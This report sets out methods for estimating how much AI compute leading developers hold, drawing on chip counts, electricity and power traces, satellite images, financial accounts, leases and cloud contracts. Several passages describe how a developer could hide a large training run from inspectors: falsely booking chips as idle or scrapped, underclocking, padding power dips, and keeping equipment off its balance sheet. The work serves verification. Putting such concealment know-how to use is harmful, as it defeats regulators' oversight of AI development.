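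Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, shares this compute with Google's cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of that compute the lab was using at the end of 2025, both for research and for running its models.

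The estimate begins with 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million H100e of TPUs. From these inputs, Epoch AI's simulation produces a total of 4.98 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. About 69% of the fleet, or 3.42 million H100e, was operating.

The next step is to estimate DeepMind's share of Google's compute. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, without specifying whether that meant half of the power, the money or the computing speed. Some of the cloud half counts as DeepMind's because it runs the lab's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates this portion at 35% of the cloud half, reasoning that Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did. It attributes 57% of the other half to DeepMind, whose research and consumer chatbots share that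 compute with advertising, maps, translation and many other uses.

lab's share: (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

lab's compute: 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the result is 1.01 to 2.55 million. The last column of the table shows how far each input could move the result if the other two stayed at their central values.

| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval | Lab's compute (million H100e) |
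|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.35–1.86 |
| Share operating | 69% | 55–88% | 1.26–2.02 |
| Lab's share | 46% | 32–67% | 1.10–2.30 |

The chip count takes by far the most research but contributes the least uncertainty. If the three errors are independent, it accounts for about 12% of the variance in the result (measured on a log scale, since the inputs multiply), the operating share for 25%, and the lab's share for 63%. The top of the final interval is 2.5 times the bottom. Knowing exactly how many chips Google owned would only reduce that ratio to 2.4, whereas knowing the lab's share exactly would reduce it to about 1.8.

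The chip count may be less certain than the table suggests, because Epoch AI treats the errors in its Nvidia and TPU estimates as unrelated. If both estimates were too high or too low together, the interval for the fleet would widen to roughly 4.0 to 6.1 million, which is still proportionally much narrower than the interval for the lab's share.

The figures for DeepMind's share of Google's compute are also partly guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of the total. That would be hard to fit into the half that didn't go to the cloud business, because that half also had to run Google's consumer AI products and advertising systems.

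A regulator could avoid most of this problem by asking Google, rather than DeepMind, to account for its compute. The total would then be the 3.42 million H100e operating across the company, with an interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million, whose upper end is only 1.7 times the lower. Google would also have to declare the compute it used for search, advertising and cloud customers, which would give the regulator much more to check. But an account limited to DeepMind would miss any agent training that Google moved onto another division's chips, which it could do without buying new ones.

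### What a chip register would add

A chip register like the one in Shavit's scheme would record each chip's serial number, model and owner, and delivery records would add a date and an address. An analyst could then count chips directly instead of dividing revenue by a guessed price and splitting the result between buyers. An error as large as the 1.1 million surplus Trainium2 chips would be very unlikely. The analyst could also trace chips through server makers to the company that installed them, and through later sales if owners had to report them.

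A count based on sales and shipment records would be most useful alongside a physical count. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Its orders alone would have made it look like any other large customer.

For a lab like DeepMind, though, a perfect register would improve the estimate only slightly. Even if it also recorded the day each chip went into service, the top of the interval would still be 2.1 times the bottom, because serial numbers don't show which division used a chip. For rented chips, the register would list the cloud company but not its tenant. It would also miss chips sold before it began unless their owners enrolled them, and it would depend on owners reporting failures honestly. A developer could list 1,000 working H100s as scrapped and keep using them, so an inspector would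 need to see the dead chips, or at least a receipt from whoever destroyed them.

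## Turning electricity use into computing capacity

A figure for how much electricity a developer's chips draw covers both rented and owned chips, so it avoids much of the guesswork about who uses which. OpenAI has published such a figure, and Epoch AI bases its estimate of the company's compute on it. An analyst using the figure has to know what the megawatts measure and which chips they power.

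### From megawatts to H100e

A published power figure can refer to any of four levels. The table gives the power per H100 at each level, using Epoch AI's figures for the servers and the building.

| Level | What it covers | Watts per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | The chip alone, at its design limit | 700 |
| Server power | Also its share of the server's processors, memory and fans | 1,275 |
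| IT power | Also network switches, storage and other computing equipment | 1,453 |
| Facility power | Also cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 1,740–2,030 |

An analyst who starts with facility power works back down:

H100e = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.2 has 83 MW for IT, enough to power about 57,000 H100s. The same site could instead power about 40,000 GB200s, which each need 2,090 W of IT power. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the total would be about 101,000 H100e.

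Computing capacity per megawatt varies by chip. Epoch AI's figures imply about 690 H100e per megawatt of IT power for H100s, 754 for Amazon's Trainium2, 1,009 for Google's recent TPUs and 1,210 for GB200s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates only 81,000 H100e from 170 MW of Huawei's Ascend chips, or 476 per megawatt.

All the levels in the table are maximums. An electricity bill records energy, which is average draw multiplied by time, so it needs an average PUE instead of a peak one. Peak PUE compares the whole site's maximum power with that of its IT equipment. Average PUE compares the energy each used over a period, and tends to be slightly lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other companies, unless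 there is evidence for another value. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total compute over time as electrical power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave figures of 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Friar used them to argue that OpenAI's revenue follows its compute, and didn't specify what the gigawatts measure.

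Epoch AI starts with OpenAI's own total of 1,900 MW, allowing for mistakes in that total and for up to 50 MW of rounding in either direction. It gives a 90% chance that the figure is IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because OpenAI would otherwise have surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100e. In the other 10% of cases, it treats the figure as total facility power and divides by the PUE. The central estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

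The argument based on surprisingly little compute is a bit circular, since the aim is to find out how much compute OpenAI has. But Epoch AI's separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a similar total.

Next, Epoch AI has to guess which chips draw the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling shortly before. It divides the added megawatts among chip models in proportion to the total power needed to run the chips sold of each model. In its example, Nvidia sells a million H100s at 1,500 W each and a million older A100s at 1,000 W each, so 100 MW of added capacity is counted as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

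This method puts OpenAI's ratio at about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. At that ratio, the two generations draw about the same total power, but the Blackwells supply 63% of the combined compute. A longer deployment lag would mean fewer Blackwells and less compute from the same 1.9 GW.

Finally, Epoch AI divides the power for each chip model by that chip's server power and by an overhead factor of 1.14 for other IT equipment, then adds up the results to estimate a total of 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). The last column below shows roughly how far each input could move the total on its own.

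| Input | Central value | 90% interval | OpenAI's compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power, with rounding | 1,900 MW | 1,866–1,934 MW | 1.71–1.77 |
| IT or facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 | 1.29–1.85 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's total | × 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 | 1.51–2.01 |
| Chip mix, through the deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters | 1.45–2.02 |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 | 1.47–1.99 |

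OpenAI could remove the largest downside risk by stating in one sentence what its gigawatt figures measure, but settling the chip mix would require an inventory. Even with both uncertainties, the top of the final interval is only 1.75 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for Google DeepMind, because the OpenAI estimate doesn't require guessing the company's share of a parent company's fleet.

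It is unclear whether the 1.9 GW figure includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks it probably does not. Those chips could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

The estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity in 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, sent to investors (taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). The memo described Anthropic as short of compute at a time when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a motive to guess low, and it may not have known the true figure.

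Epoch AI allows for this with a wide interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It then has to deal with a more varied fleet than OpenAI's, including Trainium2s, TPUs and Nvidia chips. It assigns about 52% of the power to Trainium2 and uses a blended efficiency for the rest:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the central estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

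Other evidence on the memo's figures is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A second site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000 H100e. With Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs added, a total above 1 million H100e is plausible. However, Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo puts its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but so could an error in the 1.4 GW figure.

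### What a meter adds

A capacity figure helps to estimate available compute. Metered energy is evidence of how much of that capacity the developer actually used, but a run that matters can be a tiny part of it. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would keep about 8,000 H100s busy for a year:

8,000 × 1.453 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 102 GWh

A fleet drawing 1.9 GW all year would use 16,600 GWh, so the run would use about 0.6% of the fleet's electricity. That is a little more than the run's 0.46% share of OpenAI's compute, because H100s do less computation per watt than the average chip in the fleet.

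An outsider could not detect a 102 GWh run in the electricity bills for a whole fleet. Suppose the bills add up to 20,000 GWh. If the average PUE was 1.20, the IT equipment used 16,667 GWh, and if it was 1.21, the equipment used 16,529 GWh. The difference, 138 GWh, is more than the entire run used. An analyst who knew only that the PUE was between 1.1 and 1.7 would have an uncertainty of about 6,400 GWh. An inspector could avoid this problem by metering the IT equipment separately from the cooling.

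Such a meter would be good for catching chips that a developer falsely booked as idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) reports that an idle H100 at a US national laboratory draws 72.5 W, about a tenth of its rated power. If a developer booked 8,000 H100s as idle but used them to generate rollouts at 600 W each, the chips would draw 4.8 MW instead of 0.6 MW. The difference would be obvious on a meter for one hall, but it would change the total for a 1.9 GW fleet by only 0.2%.

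It is harder to tell how much work busy chips are doing. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, a site with every server in use reached at most 73% of its rated IT power when running training jobs and 80% when serving customers. An analyst who assumed that a fully busy fleet draws its rated power would wrongly conclude that about a quarter of it was idle. In a 1.9 GW fleet, the gap between 73% and 80% is 133 MW, about 11 times the 12 MW that the hidden run needs. The simulations used one type of server and a few workloads, so other fleets could easily fall outside that range.

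An analyst also cannot infer from energy use how many tokens a developer produced. In the same laboratory's tests, a server running a 70-billion-parameter model was already near its maximum power draw at 25 requests per second, and extra requests beyond that mostly meant longer waits. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026), a public collection of power measurements, reports that handling 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. A developer could therefore serve its declared customers on far fewer chips than an analyst would expect and use the rest for something else.

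The developer can also save energy by slowing its chips down. In tests by Nvidia researchers Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lower clock speeds cut the chips' energy per training token by as much as 28% while slowing training by only 0.4%. Savings were smaller on GB200s, at 5% to 14%. This works because chips that are waiting for data or for other chips gain little from running fast. If a developer declared the normal settings and secretly used the efficient ones, it could run extra chips without raising its electricity bill.

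### Power by workload

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the most useful measurements for agent training. It reports the power draw of each H100 during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The figure for idle chips is from Vercellino and colleagues.

| Work | Watts per H100 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 560–660 |
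| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts | About 600 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on rollouts | 130–220 |
| Idle | 72.5 |

The training chips drew so little power because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. For the larger reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues used 68,500 GPU-hours for generation and 27,400 for training, which works out to an average of about 490 W per GPU. An analyst who assumed pretraining power levels would underestimate the GPU-hours by more than a fifth.

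If an inspector could meter them separately, a pool of training chips drawing 150 W each next to a pool of generating chips drawing 600 W each would be a fairly distinctive sign of reinforcement learning. Readings from the generating chips alone would reveal little, because generating rollouts is a form of inference. Better scheduling would also weaken the contrast by keeping the training chips busier.

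Changes in power over time give a few more clues about the workload. Wang and colleagues measured the power draw of individual chips every tenth of a second. During fine-tuning, power drops sharply and regularly when the software pauses to save a copy of the model. During serving, power rises while the chip reads a prompt and falls while it writes the answer, but under continuous load it doesn't drop to idle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models the power of a whole inference site from these shifts between reading, writing and idling. Rollouts also involve reading and writing, so their power traces should look much like those of customer inference.

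The timing of a site's electricity use can also help show whether it is serving customers. Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site using request patterns from Microsoft's cloud, and its load rose after 9 am, fell after 10 pm and was lower at weekends. Agent training need not follow office hours, so a flat load at a site said to serve local customers would be worth questioning. But the daily pattern faded in the simulation when the site was heavily used, and a developer with customers around the world would have a flatter load anyway.

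All of these measurements come from people who had no reason to disguise their work. A cheat could add pointless calculations to fill the dips in power use, or cap the power of its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to classify workloads from power use when the opponent is a state. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them record the power use of each declared workload on those particular chips.

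### Satellites and permits

Without a meter, an analyst can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead removes the heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

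Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI estimates that figures for a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

Permits provide a partly independent check. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, though this is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's estimates from six sources, including the substations, cooling and turbines, ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147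 MW.

Satellite images can also help to date the start of operations. Epoch AI judged that one of Huawei's buildings at Horinger was running in August 2026, based partly on the coloured streaks that spinning fans create in images of its cooling towers. Such streaks are better evidence of use than a construction permit, but they don't show how many of the chips inside are working.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It finds sites through news, company announcements and its own searches, and warns that it could miss many sites below 100 MW. Finishing the 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months on 32,000 H100s would take about 46 MW of IT power, which is below that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips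 rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

### Power that the records miss

A utility's records leave out electricity that a data centre generates itself. The Abilene campus, for example, has its own gas turbines, so an analyst who looked only at its grid connection could underestimate its capacity. Adding the turbines to the grid connection could overestimate it if they are there as backup. Fuel deliveries would help show whether they are, because backup turbines burn little gas.

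Shared sites are a problem even when the total power figure is accurate, and many sharing arrangements are secret. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX had previously reported about 1 GW for the two together. Anyone who kept assigning that gigawatt to SpaceX's own AI lab would have credited the lab with chips rented to Anthropic, and might have looked for a training run to explain them.

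The readings that would settle these questions usually exist, but outsiders rarely get them. According to Vercellino and colleagues, the largest cloud companies treat their sites' loads as business secrets. A confidential supply contract could also prevent the utility from releasing the load data. Companies that rent out space in smaller data centres often have little idea how much power each rack or server uses, so an investigator who obtained the electricity bill might still be unable to divide it between the tenants.

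## Estimating owned compute from capital spending, depreciation and leases

A company's accounts cover equipment spending at all its sites, including unannounced ones. For a developer that owns its chips, they are one of the few public ways to check for undeclared hardware. A company that left a big cluster out of its accounts would be deceiving its investors and financial auditors as well as its regulator. But accounts are in dollars, and they usually lump AI chips together with other equipment.

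### How a chip enters the accounts

Suppose a company pays $36,000 for an H100 and the chip's share of a server. The $36,000 is capital expenditure, meaning spending on something the company expects to use for years, and it appears in the cash flow statement. The hardware also becomes an asset on the balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes. Until the hardware is ready to use, the company usually records its cost there as "construction in progress".

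Once the chip is in service, the company spreads its cost over an estimated useful life and records a portion each year as an expense called depreciation. With a six-year life and equal instalments, depreciation is $6,000 a year. After two years the chip's value on the balance sheet is $24,000, although the chip is as fast as when it was new. An analyst estimating capacity therefore needs the original $36,000, known as the gross cost.

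If a company publishes its depreciation but not the gross cost, the analyst can work backwards:

gross cost = annual depreciation × useful life

H100e owned = gross cost × chip share ÷ price per H100e

The chip share excludes spending on items such as buildings and power equipment. If the price per chip includes its share of the server, the chip share must include whole servers too. For example, suppose a company reports $1 billion of annual depreciation on its AI data centres, 80% of the cost was for servers, and servers cost $36,000 per H100e. The company would own about 89,000 H100e if it depreciates them over four years, or about 133,000 if it depreciates them over six.

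The useful life is management's estimate, and the large cloud companies have both raised and lowered theirs. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same for its servers in 2023. In 2025 Meta raised its estimate for some servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five.

Multiplying annual depreciation by the new life after such a change gives the wrong cost for the servers, because the company spreads only their remaining value over the remaining years. A company with $60 billion of servers halfway through a four-year life has $30 billion still to depreciate. If it extends the life to six years, it spreads that $30 billion over four more years, or $7.5 billion a year. Multiplying by six gives $45 billion, a quarter less than the servers cost.

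Annual depreciation can also greatly understate a fast-growing company's year-end fleet, because it reflects the average fleet over the year. A chip that enters service on 1 October, for example, adds only three months of depreciation to that year's total.

### A test on SpaceX

SpaceX is a good test case because it has published both financial accounts and chip counts. It acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and its AI segment combines xAI with the social network X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives a useful life of five to six years for servers and networking equipment.

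GPU depreciation in the segment's research and development (R&D) costs rose by $1,673 million in 2025. To get the 2025 total, this increase must be added to the 2024 level, which SpaceX doesn't give. However, R&D depreciation on equipment rose by $321 million in 2024, from a low base because xAI had only started in 2023, and Epoch AI independently estimates about $300 million for Colossus 1 that year. The total for 2025 was therefore about $2.0 billion.

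The price is less certain. Epoch AI's Hopper prices, plus the premium for a complete server, come to roughly $30,000 to $41,000 per chip, with a midpoint of about $36,000. Applying the same price per H100e to Blackwells is a rough assumption, but rental prices support it. In the August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI uses, a GB200 cost $3.30 an hour, which works out at $1.30 per H100e-hour, the same as an H100.

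The last step is to find out what was running. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers from about February 2025 and later added 30,000 Blackwells. The first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 were online by October. The average over the year was therefore between 265,000 and 345,000 H100e, depending mostly on when the 30,000 Blackwells arrived. The total at the end of the year was 554,000 H100e.

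The table compares these counts with three estimates from the accounts, all at $36,000 per H100e.

| Starting figure | Four-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life | Fleet from chip counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU depreciation in 2025, about $2.0 billion | 220,000 | 280,000 | 330,000 | 265,000–345,000 on average |
| GPU depreciation in early 2026, about $4.8 billion a year | 530,000 | 670,000 | 800,000 | 554,000 at the end of 2025, 832,000 by April |
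| Gross cost of servers and networking at the end of 2025, $22.7 billion | 630,000 | 630,000 | 630,000 | 554,000, possibly more |

The method works well for the average fleet in 2025. With SpaceX's stated useful life of five to six years, both estimates fall within the range from the chip counts, while a four-year life gives too few chips. But treating the 2025 result as the year-end fleet would miss 40% to 50% of the chips.

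A quarterly figure is more up to date. SpaceX's GPU depreciation in the first quarter of 2026 was $908 million higher than a year earlier, when depreciation on about 190,000 Hoppers would have been roughly $0.3 billion. That makes about $1.2 billion for the quarter, or $4.8 billion a year. Depreciation over six years, as Epoch AI assumed, would imply $29 billion of GPU hardware, but SpaceX had only $23.9 billion of servers and networking equipment in total at the end of March. A five-year schedule would imply $24 billion, so most of the chips are probably depreciated over five years.

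The gross cost in the notes to the accounts is better still, because using it doesn't require assuming a useful life. It gives an estimate of 630,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 14% above Epoch AI's count. Some of the excess is probably equipment unrelated to Colossus, such as servers for X. The price range alone allows estimates from 550,000 to 750,000.

Both sides of this test depend heavily on SpaceX's own statements. The test shows that the arithmetic can recover a chip count from honest accounts, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on dishonest ones.

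### What the balance sheet adds

SpaceX's accounts also provide some evidence of when a second cluster of 110,000 Blackwells started running at Colossus 2. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that any of it was running by the end of 2025, and thinks all of it was online by April 2026. At $36,000 per H100e, the cluster would have cost about $10 billion. SpaceX reported that its servers and networking equipment grew by only $1.2 billion in the first quarter, while construction in progress grew by $9.4 billion, from $4.6 billion to $14.0 billion.

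So SpaceX can't have moved most of the cluster into service on its books during that quarter. Either it did so before the end of December, or the cluster was still under construction for accounting purposes at the end of March. The second fits the price better, since the first would mean SpaceX had paid only about $27,000 per H100e. But SpaceX received $1.2 billion in unspecified "product rebates" that quarter, so it may well have paid less than the usual price for its chips. Construction in progress also covers rockets and later data-centre expansion, so the $9.4 billion is not all for one cluster.

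The balance sheet is a better guide to owned compute than capital expenditure. The AI segment's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025, but the gross cost of SpaceX's servers, networking equipment and data-centre infrastructure rose by $18.5 billion. One reason for the difference is that capital expenditure counts only cash already paid. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had recorded $10.6 billion of equipment purchases it had not yet paid for, and in the first quarter it had acquired another $2.7 billion of equipment through other financing. A chip estimate based only on cash payments would miss all of this equipment, though not all of it was AI hardware.

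The accounts also roughly indicate what the chips were for. In its AI segment, SpaceX records depreciation on research chips under R&D and the cost of serving customers under "cost of revenue". Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, R&D rose by $1,471 million, including the $908 million of GPU depreciation, while cost of revenue rose by $5 million. SpaceX evidently booked almost all of its additional chips to research. If a developer with similar accounts told a regulator that its new chips were serving customers, the regulator would have good grounds to ask why the developer had told its investors something different.

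Even so, the accounts could not reveal a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of concern here. Completing that run in three months would take 32,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.2 billion, or 5% of SpaceX's servers and networking equipment. The price is uncertain by about 15% in either direction, so the estimate of owned chips could be off by more than the run would need.

### Where segment reporting stops

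Public companies report results for a few large business segments, and an AI lab is rarely one of them. SpaceX does report an AI segment, but it includes a social network. At Meta and Alphabet, separating the lab from the rest of the company takes a lot of guesswork.

Meta needs AI chips both for its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and for the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e of its own in operation at the end of 2025. It estimates the lab's share at a median of 52%, with a 90% interval of 33% to 81%, or about 570,000 to 1.39 million H100e. The 8,000 H100s needed for a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP are about 1% of the difference between the low and high ends of that interval.

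Meta's most useful disclosure on the split came in early 2025, when it said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. This sounds like a cap of one half on the lab's share, but the core business also includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. If 51% of capital expenditure went to the core business, generative AI got 49%, and its share of AI spending alone was

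49% ÷ AI's share of all capital expenditure.

If 70% of Meta's capital expenditure was for AI, generative AI could have received up to 70% of the AI spending. If 60% was for AI, the limit rises to 82%. Both limits assume that "most" means 51%, but it might mean 80%, which would make the true share far lower. Meta gave this guidance before its hiring spree for the lab later that year, so the plan may have changed.

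The other evidence is thin. Meta said in late 2024 that it would train frontier models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which was then about 15% of its AI compute. In mid-2025, industry analysts said on a podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the lab. These estimates are compatible, but nobody outside Meta can check them. Recommendation models are also large transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) that train on thousands of GPUs, so a big training cluster labelled "recommendations" would not look unusual.

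Alphabet reported $16.76 billion in costs for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. It describes these as primarily shared AI research and development, but they also include philanthropy, some legal and personnel costs, and certain fines. Because the total was still growing, Epoch AI estimates that the AI research portion was running at $15–20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

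To convert this into chips, an analyst has to guess how much went on compute and what the compute cost:

H100e = annual spending × compute share ÷ (cost per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI thinks Google's cost could be below $1 per H100e-hour because Google relies heavily on its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. At $1, the estimate is about 1 million H100e if half of the $17.5 billion goes to compute, 600,000 if the share is 30%, and 1.2 million if it is 60%. Salaries and data account for much of the rest, and the $17.5 billion may leave out research that is closely tied to a product.

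A comparison with OpenAI gives some support for the middle of that range. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, and used roughly 900,000 H100e for R&D. Epoch AI considers Alphabet's figure only weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research, and leaves the figure out of its main model of DeepMind's compute.

A new US accounting rule will help a little. SpaceX explains that, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, companies must show how much of each main expense line is depreciation and how much is staff pay. Analysts will then be able to see how much of Alphabet's or Meta's R&D spending is depreciation. But the rule doesn't require companies to separate GPUs from other equipment, or recommendation research from work on agents.

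### Leases and legal owners

When a company leases equipment for more than a year, it normally records on its balance sheet both the right to use the equipment and the debt it owes for it. The debt is the present value of the fixed payments, meaning their total minus interest, so it is much smaller than the total when the interest rate is high. At the end of 2025, SpaceX still had $1,681 million to pay on finance leases, which are leases that resemble purchases, but recorded a debt of only $1,237 million because the average rate was 22.6%. An analyst who treated the payments as the cost of hardware would overestimate that cost by more than a third.

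Leases of a year or less stay off SpaceX's balance sheet and appear only as an expense. They cost SpaceX $267 million in 2025, up from $25 million two years earlier. The accounts don't list what it leased. Even if SpaceX had spent it all on H100s at $2 an hour, it could have rented about 15,000 for the full year. That is a small number compared with Colossus, but enough for 1.9 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

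A signed lease also stays off the balance sheet until the equipment becomes available. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had signed leases worth $1,627 million that had not yet begun, with an average term of 7.2 years. An analyst should treat these as a clue to future capacity and leave them out of the current total.

Companies sometimes raise money by selling equipment and immediately leasing it back. SpaceX did this with AI hardware in late 2025 and again in January 2026, in deals with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. Under accounting rules these deals didn't count as sales, so SpaceX kept the hardware on its balance sheet and recorded the money it received as debt. That debt stood at $9.0 billion at the end of March, which would buy about 250,000 H100e at $36,000 each.

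A chip register based on legal title might list this hardware under Valor, while the accounts list it under SpaceX, so adding the two sources together would count it twice. Such a register could also have listed a local government as a major owner of AI hardware. In 2024, SpaceX's AI business transferred servers and networking equipment to a local government and leased them back to reduce its property tax. The government paid with $700 million of bonds issued to the company itself, and the deal had no effect on the balance sheet.

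### Equipment on someone else's books

Joint ventures and special-purpose companies (companies set up to hold a particular project) can keep equipment off the user's balance sheet. SpaceX owns 49.9% of Stateline Power, which will rent generating equipment to SpaceX's data-centre campus. A subsidiary of the energy company Solaris owns the other 50.1% and manages the equipment. SpaceX doesn't control the activities that matter most to the venture's finances, so it leaves Stateline's generators out of its assets and lists only an investment, worth $86 million at the end of 2025.

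The same treatment could apply to chips. A developer might be the only user of a $10 billion cluster but list just a small stake in the company that owns it, especially if that company had borrowed most of the money. The developer's gross cost would then be accurate but exclude the cluster. An analyst would have to find it by looking in the notes to the accounts for the rent, the stake or a guarantee of the company's debts.

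*The next Enron?* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported an estimate of $1.65 trillion in hidden AI debt at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Off-balance-sheet obligations can still be public, so they don't necessarily involve the deception suggested by the comparison with Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in special-purpose companies. SpaceX, for example, disclosed its unstarted leases and its stake in Stateline in the notes to its financial statements.

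Totals like this are also very hard to convert into chip counts. SpaceX listed $25.5 billion of non-cancellable contracts as of the end of 2025, mainly for AI infrastructure, cloud capacity and other services, but the figure also included a $19.6 billion purchase of radio spectrum. That left at most about $5.9 billion for everything else. Meta had about $30 billion of such commitments falling due in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while its publicly reported cloud deals came to only $7–8 billion a year. An investigator would need to see the contracts to know how much of the difference was for compute.

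## Tracing rented compute through cloud contracts, credits and equity deals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their balance sheets are little help in counting the chips they use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all of them except Meta rented chips out on a large scale. To estimate how much compute a tenant rents, an investigator starts with the tenant's payments to its suppliers and then looks for those payments in the suppliers' accounts.

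### From a cloud bill to a number of chips

The conversion takes one line:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The formula needs the spending rate on a particular date, and OpenAI's was rising fast. If it rose smoothly, it went from about $10 billion a year at the start of 2025 to about $24.4 billion a year at the end. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of the year is 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million it gets from electrical power. On the smooth path, that corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour:

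$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

The full-year total of $16.3 billion would give only 1.09 million because it reflects the average fleet over the year, as annual depreciation does. Epoch AI's estimate has a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

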